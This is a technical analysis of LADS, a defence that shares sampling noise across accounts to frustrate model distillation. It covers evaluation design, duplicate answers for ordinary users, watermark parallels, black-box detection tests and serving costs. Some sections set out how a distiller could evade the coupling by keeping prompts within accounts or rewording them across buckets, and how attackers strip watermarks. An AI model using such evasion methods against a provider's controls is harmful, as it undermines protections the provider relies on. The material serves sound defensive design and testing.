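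A test of LADS also needs to specify the number of accounts and how the distiller divides prompts among them. A reasonable set of tests would try both 667 prompts per account and several thousand. It should cover accounts that all ask about the same subjects, accounts that each keep to one subject, and accounts that mix in unrelated requests. The provider should group these prompts with its actual bucketing function, since using a list of known rewordings would make the grouping unrealistically accurate.

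For each setting, the provider would train the same starting model on different collections.

| Training data | What the student's score reveals |
|---|---|
| All answers, with independent noise | What the distiller gets without the defence |
| All answers, under LADS | What a passive distiller gets with it |
| The answers from one account | The value left if every other account adds nothing |
| One account's answers, copied up to the full number | The effect of repetition alone |
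| LADS answers that the distiller has filtered and deduplicated | What a more careful distiller gets |
| Smaller sets of independent answers | How the score depends on the amount of data |

The last row converts the result into an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would produce the same score. If 75,000 LADS answers produce the same score as 25,000 independent ones, the distiller has lost two-thirds of the value of its queries. Measuring the effective sample size this way requires no assumptions about Lipschitz constants or the correlation between gradients, and it lets the provider compare settings that produce very different raw scores.

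For each collection of answers, the provider should search separately for the best learning rate and number of passes, then compute the final score on problems not used in that search. The provider should repeat the whole comparison, including collecting the answers, with a new secret key each time. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of r runs has a standard error of 2√(2/r). With eight runs per collection, the standard error is 1 point, which is small enough to detect a difference of 3 or 4 points with some confidence.

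The students should then be trained further and measured again. One branch should use general instructions, because Sheikh found damage after such training that the first score did not show. Another should use reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with the same number of steps for every student. If the LADS student catches up within a few updates, the defence has delayed the distiller by only those updates.

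Alongside the scores, the provider should record the number of distinct seeds, how often each was used, and how similar the coupled answers were. If LADS has no effect, these records can be used to tell whether the accounts rarely shared a seed or whether shared seeds failed to make the answers alike. The provider should try larger buckets in the first case, and smaller buckets or a different sampling rule in the second. It should also decide before the first run how large a loss would justify using LADS, so that it doesn't choose a threshold afterwards to fit a favourable result on one test.

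## Checking what ordinary users receive

A customer with one account gets the model's usual answers, each independent of the last. These guarantees don't extend across customers. Two people who each send their first prompt in a given bucket share the same noise. If their prompts are also identical, they can get the same essay, business name or "random" number, and they wouldn't know unless they compared answers.

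Diao and colleagues checked image quality for ordinary customers by generating images for one fixed account. The FID to real images was 2.06 with the large teacher and 3.53 with the small one, similar to the published results for these models. They report no test across several accounts, which would be needed to detect duplication between accounts.

### How often answers match anyway

Customers who send the same prompt sometimes get the same answer by chance. If answer i has probability pᵢ, two independent draws match with probability

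P(match) = Σ pᵢ²

For "Name a colour", the chance that two independent answers match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Full coupling raises it to 1, an increase of 62 percentage points. The increase is small when the model nearly always gives one answer and grows as its answers become more varied.

The share m of the most common answer is enough for a rough estimate of the sum. The sum is at least m², which that answer alone contributes, and at most m, because no probability exceeds m.

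Three studies have repeatedly asked language models for random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports sending one model 200 requests for each of several kinds of random choice. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial models for six numbers between 1 and 49, sending each of four wordings 50 times. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked several models for a password 50 times each, always in a new conversation.

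| Request | Model | Share of the most common answer | Chance that two customers match without coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 10 | Instruction-tuned model | 97% | 94 to 97% |
| Coin flip | Instruction-tuned model | 85% | about 75% |
| Number from 1 to 100 | Instruction-tuned model | 78% | 61 to 78% |
| Six numbers from 1 to 49 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 92 to 96% |
| Six numbers from 1 to 49 | Grok 4.5 | 8% | 1 to 8% |
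| Password | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 13 to 36% |

The two rows for six numbers use the same wording. When the prompt mentioned a lottery, the share of Grok's most common ticket rose from 8 to 72 percent, so a provider should test several wordings of each request. Żatuchin could not rule out that some services had returned stored copies of earlier answers, which would also cause repeated answers.

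Under full coupling, a thousand people asking for lottery numbers for the first time could all get the same numbers, and would have to share the prize if those numbers won. GPT-5.6 Luna would give most of them the same numbers even without coupling.

Passwords are a more serious problem. Anyone could open a new account, send "Please generate a password" and receive the same password that other new customers get for those words. Repeating the request would reveal the passwords that customers get on their second and third requests, and so on. Irregular already advises people not to use passwords written by a model, because they follow predictable patterns. But the 50 from GPT-5.2 were nearly all different, and coupling would let a stranger look them up. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested chose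 four-digit PINs almost uniformly, but coupling would make these just as easy to look up.

Irregular found that coding agents sometimes make up passwords and write them into a program's configuration files without the customer asking for one. An agent that calls a proper random number generator avoids the problem, because the password then doesn't depend on the sampling noise.

### A class, a second opinion and a shared account

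Suppose 30 students paste the same essay assignment into a chatbot. Twenty have never sent a prompt in that bucket, six have sent one and four have sent two. If their prompts are otherwise identical, the 20 students all get the same essay, the six get a second and the four get a third, so their teacher would reasonably suspect copying. If one of the 20 asks for another version, that student now has one earlier prompt in the bucket and gets the essay that the six received.

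Different wording would make the essays less alike, since shared noise has a weaker effect on reworded questions. Anything the service adds to the prompt, such as a student's name or notes from earlier conversations, would also make them less alike.

Users who share sampling noise also share mistakes. Suppose the model makes a certain factual error in 10 percent of its essays. With independent noise, an average of three of the 30 students get the error, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If all 30 share a seed, the average is still three, but there is a 90 percent chance that nobody gets the error and a 10 percent chance that everybody does.

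Narrow buckets increase this kind of duplication because most customers send only one or two prompts to each, and so have the same low counts. Duplication is most extreme when a service lets people use it without logging in and treats every visit as a new account. Each visitor then starts at a count of one, so everyone who opens with the same question gets the same answer, even after reloading the page, until the provider changes its key.

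A person with two accounts may use one to check the other. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, two independent answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and agreeing answers are right 0.49/0.58 ≈ 84 percent of the time. With shared noise, the two answers always agree but are still right only 70 percent of the time, so the second answer adds nothing. Two colleagues who compare answers face the same problem, and they can't tell whether their counts happen to match.

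When a firm's employees all work through one account, they never share noise with each other because their requests all raise the same set of counts, though they may share it with outsiders. The same is true of customers of a reseller that uses one account. A distiller among those customers would also get independent answers, and the provider could notice something unusual only from the account's high volume.

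Resellers that rotate requests through many accounts can cause the opposite problem. If a customer's first request goes through account A and the second through account B, both may have a count of one, in which case the customer asks for a new version and gets the old one back.

### The sameness of longer answers

Essays and stories rarely match word for word by chance, so Σ pᵢ² is close to zero and coupling can add many exact copies. Their content varies much less than their wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity between answers using embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

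Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They found that answers expressing clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. With newer models, they also reproduced the average similarity between answers from one model, at 0.805.

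They did not dispute that models tend to repeat certain ideas. Of the metaphors about time that they collected from 15 models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. Two people who ask for such a metaphor will therefore probably both get a river even without coupling, and coupling would mainly give them the same sentence about it. For a customer who wants an original idea, much of the loss would occur even if the provider did not couple responses.

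One-word answers are easy to compare because they either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for one-word answers, repeating each request eight times per model. The models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" made up 46 percent of the answers to "Pick a word". In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of responses. At the low end, the most common virtue, honesty, accounted for only 23 percent. These shares pool all the models, so a provider can't use them as its own model's match rate. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

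Training and output format both affect this baseline. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 models before and after training to follow instructions, and all 15 chose numbers less evenly afterwards. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), asking for JSON raised the share of answers that were "serendipity" from 41 to 64 percent. Coupling would therefore add fewer duplicate answers to that request in JSON than in ordinary chat.

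### Lessons from watermarks

Designers of text watermarks have dealt with a version of this problem, because many watermarks replace fresh noise with noise computed from a key. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, distinguish two properties. A weakly distortion-free watermark gives each individual answer its normal probability. A strongly distortion-free one also gives sets of answers their normal joint probability, so the probability of getting x and then y is p(x) × p(y), as with independent draws. By these definitions, LADS is strongly distortion-free within an account but only weakly so across accounts.

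When keys repeat, a sampler can have one of the two properties without the other. For a given prompt and key, a sampler that takes all its randomness from the key always picks the same token. If that token has probability p(t), the key's output overlaps with the model's distribution by only p(t). The average overlap across keys is Σ p(t)², so Wu and colleagues arrive at a distortion of 1 − Σ p(t)². Full coupling raises the chance that two customers who send the same prompt get the same token by the same amount.

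No detectable watermark can be strongly distortion-free when keys repeat, and LADS has a similar limit. Any coupling that hinders a distiller also affects every other group of customers with matching prompts and counts. The provider can avoid this only by treating some accounts differently.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues show how a test can miss the effect. With one answer per prompt, the weakly distortion-free watermarks caused no significant loss of quality. The researchers then generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each prompt's average score with and without a watermark. On translation, two runs without a watermark differed by 0.77 points of BLEU, a standard quality score, while a run with a Gumbel-max watermark differed from one without by 5.64 points.

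This is about what we would expect if all 100 watermarked answers to a prompt were identical. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single answer's score. The difference between two averages of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of σ√(2/100) ≈ 0.14σ. If one of the averages instead comes from a single answer repeated 100 times, the standard deviation becomes σ√(1 + 1/100) ≈ 1.005σ, which is 7.1 times as large. The measured ratio is 5.64/0.77 ≈ 7.3. If the answers were identical, the watermark need not have lowered the average quality over all prompts, but everyone who sent a given prompt would have received the same answer, good or bad.

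SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in Gemini, avoids some repeated seeds by leaving tokens unmarked. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that computes each seed from a secret key and the last four tokens. If the software has already used the same four tokens to compute a seed, it samples the next token in the ordinary way.

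The software can store the four-token contexts from only the current answer or from the last K answers. With a larger K, the watermark leaves larger sets of answers undistorted, but it is harder to detect and takes more computation. In most experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used K = 1 and accepted some loss of variety between answers.

They also ran a live test on about 20 million Gemini answers. The rates of positive and negative ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence about the quality of single answers, but people who rate one answer at a time can't tell whether other users received the same one, so LADS could pass such a test however much duplication it caused.

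### Exemptions and separate groups

Diao and colleagues concede that researchers who deliberately send equivalent prompts through many accounts would get less varied samples. They recommend that providers offer them approved access without coupling. Suppose a team uses 50 accounts to estimate how often a model answers one question correctly, and the true rate is 80 percent. Independent answers give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If all 50 accounts share a seed, the team gets the same answer 50 times and will estimate either 0 or 100 percent.

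Coupling can help researchers who compare accounts instead of averaging them, just as common random numbers help researchers compare simulations. For example, it would help an auditor test whether the model gives men and women different advice. But an auditor who wants to see what ordinary customers receive may not want to identify themselves by applying for special access.

The provider could give an approved team, or a school's students, a single set of bucket counts for all their accounts. No two of the group's requests would then share noise, just as in a firm with one account. A distiller who obtained this arrangement would also get independent answers, but the provider would see the combined volume under one name.

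For customers who don't apply for anything, the provider could randomly assign every account to one of G permanent groups, each with its own secret key. Diao and colleagues do not propose this, but every account would keep both guarantees. Two customers with matching prompts and counts would share noise only if they were in the same group. The table assumes such matches between the two customers and among a distiller's accounts. The last two columns give the distiller's effective sample size as a share of the answers collected, which is 1/[1 + (K − 1)/G] for K accounts.

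| Groups | Pairs sharing noise in a class of 30 | Distiller with 100 accounts | Distiller with 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 435 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 10 | about 44 | 9% | 0.04% |
| 100 | about 4 | 50% | 0.4% |

Dividing users into 100 groups would remove nearly all the duplication within a class and still make almost all of a very large distiller's answers redundant. A distiller with only 100 accounts would keep half the value of its collection, so the provider has to decide which size of campaign matters most. Grouping reduces duplication less across the public as a whole. If 10,000 people send the same popular prompt at the same count, each group's answer still goes to about 100 of them.

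### What to measure

Two test accounts, A and B, can supply most of the data. The provider sends the same prompt 200 times from each, with no other requests in that bucket. A's tenth answer shares noise with B's tenth but not with B's eleventh. The match rate for answers in the same position therefore shows the effect of coupling, and the rate for answers in different positions shows how often answers match without it. The second rate is the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing from studies of similarity. For "Name a colour", answers should match 100 percent of the time in the same position and about 38 percent of the time in different positions.

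With 200 equal-count pairs, the standard error of the match rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. Using 200 new accounts once each would be a mistake, because they would all have a count of one and receive the same draw.

| Check | Data | Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for one account | Graded answers from A | Answers with coupling switched off | A consistent difference, which suggests a faulty sampler |
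| Variety for one account | Number of distinct answers from A | Answers with coupling switched off | Fewer distinct answers, which suggests reused seeds |
| Duplicates between accounts | A and B at equal counts | A and B at unequal counts | Many extra matches where customers expect an answer of their own |
| Shared mistakes | Cases where A and B are both wrong at equal counts | The same at unequal counts | Errors that coincide much more often |
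| Spread among real customers | Number of accounts that used each seed | Limit that the provider has set | Large groups of customers on one seed |

The provider should repeat the third check for each type of prompt, because an average over all traffic would hide the worst cases. The types should include requests for random picks, passwords, names, creative writing, school assignments, code and personal advice, in both plain text and JSON. Checking whether two answers match exactly is enough for short answers, but for long ones the provider should also record the lengths of the identical opening and the longest shared passage.

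These tests should run on the complete service, including its standard instructions and any stored information about the customer. Testing the bare model would overestimate duplication if the service normally adds different text to each person's prompt. Some test accounts should be new, with nothing stored, because new customers are the most likely to share both a count and a prompt.

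## Detecting the control and working around it

### What one account can reveal

A customer who suspects that a provider uses LADS can send any prompts from one account, analyse the answers in any way, and still learn nothing. Cryptographers have a precise definition of this kind of secrecy. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original. The tester may choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers, and may also query the original model for comparison. In the case of LADS, the definition requires the gap

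|P(alarm when the service uses LADS) − P(alarm when it samples normally)|

to be negligible. A test that raises a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary services would then raise one on practically 5 percent of services with LADS, so its alarms would mean nothing.

For a single account, LADS meets this definition if F_κ is secure, because the account never gets the same seed twice. Christ and colleagues rely on the same condition. In their scheme, the random number for token j of answer i is F(r⁽ⁱ⁾, j), where r⁽ⁱ⁾ identifies the answer, and these numbers look random as long as no pair (r⁽ⁱ⁾, j) repeats. They consider using a counter as the identifier but reject it because the detector would have to try every value the counter had ever taken. LADS has no detector, so it can use the bucket and the count as the identifier.

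Watermark designers can't solve the problem by adding more keys. Wu and colleagues show that a detector that tries M keys has a false-positive rate of 1 − (1 − p₀)^M, where p₀ is the rate for one key. With p₀ at 0.1 percent and 1,000 keys, it would wrongly flag 63 percent of human texts. Designers therefore have to reuse keys, which can make a watermark detectable even to someone with one account. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) states that several watermarks designed to preserve the model's distribution are detectable.

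The guarantee covers only the text of the answers, so it would not help a provider whose response times or error messages revealed the bucket count. It also stops applying once a customer sees an answer from another account.

### What two accounts can reveal

Suppose two new accounts send the same prompt, and no answer to it has a probability above one in a million. With independent noise, their answers match with a probability of at most one in a million, because the match rate can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer. Under full LADS, both accounts have a count of one and share a seed, so their answers almost always match. The exceptions come from rounding differences between servers, or from a service that adds different text to each customer's prompt. A single match is therefore at least about a million times more likely with coupling than without. After seeing one, someone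 who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against coupling should put them at least at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

The answer doesn't have to be very long. If no token ever had a probability above 0.8, a 62-token answer would have a probability of at most 0.8⁶² ≈ 0.000001. Real text contains many tokens that are almost certain given the text before them, and these barely lower the answer's probability, but a page of fiction should be more than long enough.

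A match could have another cause, such as a service that stores answers and returns them to anyone who sends the same prompt. Repeating the prompt from both accounts shows which explanation is right. A stored answer comes back unchanged, while LADS gives both accounts the same new answer.

Partial coupling, short answers and low temperatures all make the test's results less clear. The table shows how many pairs of answers a tester would need for a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent and a detection rate of at least 95 percent. Each pair comes from sending the same prompt from two accounts with equal counts. The table assumes that the tester knows how often independent answers match.

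| Request | Pairs that share a seed | Match rate without coupling | Match rate with coupling | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, varied answer | all | below 0.000001 | nearly 1 | 1 |
| Long, varied answer | 70% | below 0.000001 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Long, varied answer | 10% | below 0.000001 | 0.10 | 29 |
| "Name a colour", temperature 1 | all | 0.38 | 1 | 4 |
| "Name a colour", temperature 1 | 70% | 0.38 | 0.81 | 14 |
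| "Name a colour", temperature 0.1 | all | 0.988 | 1 | about 250 |
| "Name a colour", temperature 0.1 | 70% | 0.988 | 0.996 | about 1,100 |

A provider can't hide the coupling of long answers just by sharing seeds less often. Even if only 10 percent of pairs share a seed, which would do little to protect the model, a tester needs just 29 pairs to detect the coupling. Mixing shared and fresh noise within each answer is harder to detect because the answers become similar but not identical, so the tester has to measure something such as how far they match from the start. At temperature zero, sampling uses no randomness, so there is no coupling to detect.

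A distiller that sends the same prompts from many accounts can detect the control without a special test, because duplicate responses will turn up in its own data. It can then delete the duplicates and close the accounts that add nothing, which saves money but does not recover the missing information.

### Tests that researchers already use

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, developed tests for several kinds of watermark that need only prompts and answers. The one closest to LADS looks for a lack of variety. It targets watermarks that take their noise from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place for each answer. With n starting places, one prompt can have at most n different answers, and N requests are expected to produce

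n × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^N]

distinct ones. For 1,000 requests this is about 251 with 256 starting places and 791 with 2,048, while an ordinary model would give close to 1,000.

The researchers sent 1,000 requests to continue a story and compared the first 50 tokens of the answers, at an estimated cost of under $0.30. They calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no watermark. On three models from the Mistral and Llama 2 families, the median p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with 256 starting places and below 0.000002 with 2,048. Without a watermark, the median stayed above 0.5. The test found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

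Such a result would not rule out LADS, because one account under LADS would also receive about 1,000 distinct answers. If a tester instead sent 100 requests from each of ten new accounts, full coupling would leave only 100 distinct answers among the 1,000, and the same test would detect it easily.

Another test by Gloaguen and colleagues could detect LADS by accident. It looks for watermarks that switch off when the model repeats recent text, which the software keeps in a list. The tester asks the model to choose between two fruits 75 times with the list filled and 75 times with it empty, then compares the shares. If the software keeps a separate list for each user, the researchers suggest using several accounts to get an empty one. Under LADS, a tester who used a new account for each of the second 75 requests would get the same fruit every time, after a roughly even split in the first 75,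 and would wrongly report a watermark. This mistake is more likely because companies already use watermarks based on keyed sampling in production (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*).

Auditors use related tests to find out whether a service runs the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts and compared them with answers from a reference copy. Their best test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for changes such as compression and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 deviated from the published versions.

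*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 prompts to the API only once and ranks the answer among 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The test often caught models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. For two of three models compressed to 8 bits, its average detection rate was about 5 percent, no better than the false-alarm rate.

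Honest services also differ in temperature, penalties and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, after allowing for these differences, adapted versions of these two tests never detected a service that gave 10 percent of its short answers with a cheaper model. A new test with 200 requests detected this level of substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services.

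None of these audits could detect LADS from one account, because the service runs the advertised model with the right probabilities. Spreading an audit over many accounts makes a false alarm more likely. The two tests that use each prompt once would be largely unaffected if the prompts fell into different buckets. But if Gao and colleagues had collected the ten answers to each prompt from ten new accounts, full coupling would have given them ten copies of one answer, and they would probably have accused an honest provider of changing its model.

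Gao and colleagues also tried a test that counts only exact duplicates. It did poorly in their setting because long answers rarely match by chance, but that same rarity makes it well suited to finding coupling between accounts. Testing for LADS also requires no reference copy of the model, so the test works on closed models such as Claude.

Providers should expect outsiders to compare accounts. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They studied prompt caching, in which a service saves its processing of a prompt so it can respond faster to later prompts with the same opening. They had one user send a prompt and measured whether another user then got a faster response to a similar one. With 250 timings per condition and a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, they found caches shared between users at 7 of 17 providers. At least five providers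 made changes after the researchers told them about the results.

A shared cache can reveal that someone else recently sent a certain prompt. LADS does not leak this information, because an account's answers depend on its own prompts and counts, not on what other accounts have sent.

### How a distiller could adapt

Diao and colleagues say a distiller could make its answers more independent by keeping similar prompts within one account, or by rewording them so that they land in different buckets. They assume that the distiller would first have to work out how the provider assigns prompts to buckets. The first approach requires much less knowledge than that, since dividing prompts among accounts by subject already keeps many similar ones together.

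Sending similar prompts from the same account works because the number of different seeds used in a bucket equals the most prompts any one account has sent there. If three accounts send 40, 25 and 60 prompts to one bucket, their 125 answers come from only 60 seeds, whereas one account sending all 125 would get 125 seeds.

This has a drawback when the distiller wants many answers on one narrow subject. Suppose it wants 50,000 answers to variations of a single prompt, in line with the tens of thousands that Anthropic described, and all the variations fall into one bucket. At the average load of 667 prompts per account, it needs 75 accounts but gets only 667 separate draws. Five accounts with 10,000 prompts each would still give only 10,000 draws. To get 50,000, it must send every prompt through one account, which then carries 75 times the average load. LADS therefore pushes this distiller back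 towards the heavy single-account traffic that providers find easiest to notice and restrict.

Working around the control is easier for a distiller that covers many subjects, because it can give each account its own subject and keep the load at 667 prompts. Each account's traffic then looks unusually narrow, which the provider can see in the bucket counts it already stores for LADS. However, many genuine customers also have narrow traffic. For example, a company that uses a model to sort support requests may send nearly the same instructions thousands of times a day. High counts in a few buckets are therefore a reason to look more closely at an account, but they don't prove that it belongs to a distiller.

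Rewording prompts to change their bucket is harder, because the distiller can't see the boundaries and the new prompt must still draw out the same skill. But it doesn't have to succeed often. If 100 accounts send 667 prompts each and share every seed, they collect 66,700 answers from 667 seeds. If rewording gives 10 percent of those answers a seed of their own, the number of seeds rises to about 7,300, eleven times as many. Rewording within a bucket also helps somewhat, because shared noise has a weaker effect when the prompts differ more.

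Diao and colleagues tested imperfect buckets partly because of these strategies. But the errors in their experiments were random, whereas an adaptive distiller would choose its errors to do the most damage. The results therefore don't show the limit of what such a distiller could achieve.

A stronger test would let the opponent change everything that a customer of the real service can change. Libon and colleagues list the prompt, the system prompt (standing instructions that the customer can set), the sampling settings and the earlier turns of a conversation. A provider should check whether changing any of these moves a request to another bucket or makes coupled answers diverge.

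Harvesting a broad range of abilities also weakens the coupling, even if the distiller isn't trying to evade it. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS may be less effective in this case because the prompts touch more buckets. If 16 million prompts from 24,000 accounts fall at random over a million buckets, they use about a million seeds, compared with about 22,000 when there are 7,500 buckets. But the distiller has to collect and pay for far more data than for a single skill.

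### What has to stay secret

LADS is hard to keep secret because anyone with two accounts can detect it in a few requests. A leak could also reveal it. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed two measures against distillation. One added made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions, and the other replaced some of the model's reasoning with summaries.

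The key κ must stay secret. Christ and colleagues point out that publishing a watermark's key makes the watermark detectable but does not lower the quality of the text for anyone who ignores the key. Publishing the key for LADS would be worse, because a distiller who knew the noise would learn more from each answer than under ordinary sampling. Diao and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the inverse-cumulative rule.

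Suppose the distiller asks for a colour 100 times and knows the value of u each time. The boundary between Red and Blue must lie between the highest u that gave Red and the lowest that gave Blue. The midpoint between the two typically misses the true boundary by about 0.7/n after n answers, or 0.007 after 100. A distiller who could see only the colours would miss by about 0.05. With Gumbel-max, knowing the noise would similarly reveal limits on the ratios between token probabilities. The defence would therefore help a distiller who had both the key κ and the seeds. But the secrecy of κ rests on well-studied cryptography, and a provider can replace the key if it suspects a leak.

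The bucketing function h has no comparable protection. Diao and colleagues argue that working it out would be highly nontrivial, but concede that this difficulty "alone does not constitute a formal security guarantee". Every comparison between accounts also reveals a little about which prompts share a bucket, so h may become easier to infer as people use the service. It is easier still to approximate if the provider builds it from a publicly available embedding model. Keeping h private is worthwhile, but the provider should judge the defence by how well it works against someone who knows h roughly. Knowledge of h mainly helps an attacker who deliberately rewords prompts, because dividing prompts by subject hardly depends on it.

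Milis and colleagues measured a similar loss of secrecy for watermarks. They attacked watermarked texts without a detector, with one that returns only yes or no, and with one that scores every token. The table shows how often the attacker removed a single-key Gumbel-max watermark.

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Scores for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
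| Replacing up to 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |

The yes-or-no detector helped much less than the detailed scores. Announcing that a service uses LADS is closer to providing the yes-or-no detector, since it confirms what anyone with two accounts can find out anyway. Showing customers their bucket numbers or counts would be closer to providing the detailed scores, so these should not appear in responses, error messages or usage reports.

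A public announcement would still help some distillers, who would otherwise pay for redundant answers for months before noticing, by giving them time to reorganise their accounts. But the more capable ones will probably find the duplicates without help, and honest users have more to gain from knowing. Researchers could apply for uncoupled access, auditors could avoid mistaking duplicate answers for a changed model, and customers would have another reason not to ask a model to generate a password.

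On balance, a provider should disclose that it couples answers across accounts, but keep κ, h, the seed function and the counts private. It should also say which distillers the defence is meant to stop. Libon and colleagues warn that lawyers and policymakers may rely on a defence without knowing what kind of attacker its makers tested it against. For example, the distiller in the published LADS experiments did not try to avoid the coupling.

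## Running the control in a live service

For each request, a server running LADS must also embed the prompt, find the bucket, raise the account's count and derive the noise. Diao and colleagues expect the overhead to be manageable. They say two existing search programs, FAISS and ScaNN, can search billions of embeddings in milliseconds, but they did not time LADS in a working service.

### Time and storage

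The estimates below assume a 500-token prompt, an embedding model with 100 million parameters, and one million buckets whose centres are lists of 768 two-byte numbers.

| Step | Work | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the prompt | 100 billion operations, at 100 trillion per second | 1 ms |
| Find the nearest centre | Read 1.5 GB of centres, at 3 TB per second | 0.5 ms |
| Read and raise the count | One update to an in-memory database nearby | 1 ms |
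| Derive the start of the noise | One keyed calculation | a few microseconds |

The total is about 2.5 ms. By comparison, in *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 19.4 ms for an ordinary server to produce one more token for each of 32 requests. The customer may not have to wait the extra 2.5 ms, because the server needs no noise until it picks the first token and can look up the bucket while the model processes the prompt.

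With Gumbel-max, generating noise for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 random numbers, or 400 kB, at each step. A processor core that produces 4 GB per second would take 0.1 ms. If the service keeps only the 20 most probable tokens, it needs 20 numbers, but it must assign each number to a particular token and not to a rank. Otherwise, Red would get different noise in two prompts that rank Red and Blue differently.

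The server should also compute each number directly from the seed, the position in the answer and the token. The usual alternative is a generator that advances one step at each draw, which can become misaligned if a draw is skipped. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how Ollama, a program for running models, skips the draw when top-p leaves only one possible token. If that happened in only one of two coupled answers, their noise would no longer match from that point on.

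Storage is modest if the provider keeps counts only for the buckets that each account has used, as Diao and colleagues suggest. With 100 million accounts, 200 buckets per account, and 8 bytes for each bucket number and its count, the total is

100,000,000 × 200 × 8 bytes = 160 GB

A database that leaves half its space free and keeps three copies would need about 1 TB, whereas storing a 4-byte count for each of the million buckets for every account would take 400 TB. The update rate is also manageable, since a billion requests a day is about 11,600 per second.

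### Keeping the counts in step

An error in a count can harm the customer as well as the provider. If an account sends two requests at once, two servers may both read a count of 5 before either raises it. Both requests then get the seed for count 6, and a customer who asked for two drafts gets the same one twice. The database must therefore read and raise the count in a single step, before the model starts to answer. If the answer then fails and the customer tries again, the account skips a seed, which does not harm its answers.

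Separate data centres can cause the same fault if each keeps its own counts. The simplest remedy is to give each account a home data centre that holds its counts, though a request served on another continent may wait 100 ms or more for the reply. A provider with two data centres could instead use odd counts in one and even counts in the other. This would prevent any account from repeating a seed, but accounts served in different places would not share seeds, so a distiller with 100 accounts that each send 667 prompts to one bucket could double its separate draws from 667 to 1,334 by splitting the accounts between the two centres.

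When a server can't reach the counts, it should use fresh random noise, as it would for a research account with approved access. The customer still gets an ordinary answer, and the provider loses only the coupling. The provider should track how often each account gets fresh noise, in case a distiller finds a way to make the counts unreachable.

### Arithmetic that varies with the load

Two accounts with the same prompt and seed can still get different answers because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example in which 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that run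 on the GPU, often add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. The probabilities for one customer's prompt therefore vary slightly with how busy the service is.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a busy server with answers to the same requests processed one at a time. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens but had little in common after the first difference.

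This drift is small compared with the effect of rewording the prompt. Outputs that match for hundreds of tokens correspond to a distance d of at most a few thousandths per token. If rewording already gives d = 0.02, adding 0.002 for rounding lowers the average position that Gumbel-max guarantees for the first difference from about 25 tokens to about 23. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the two prompts are identical.

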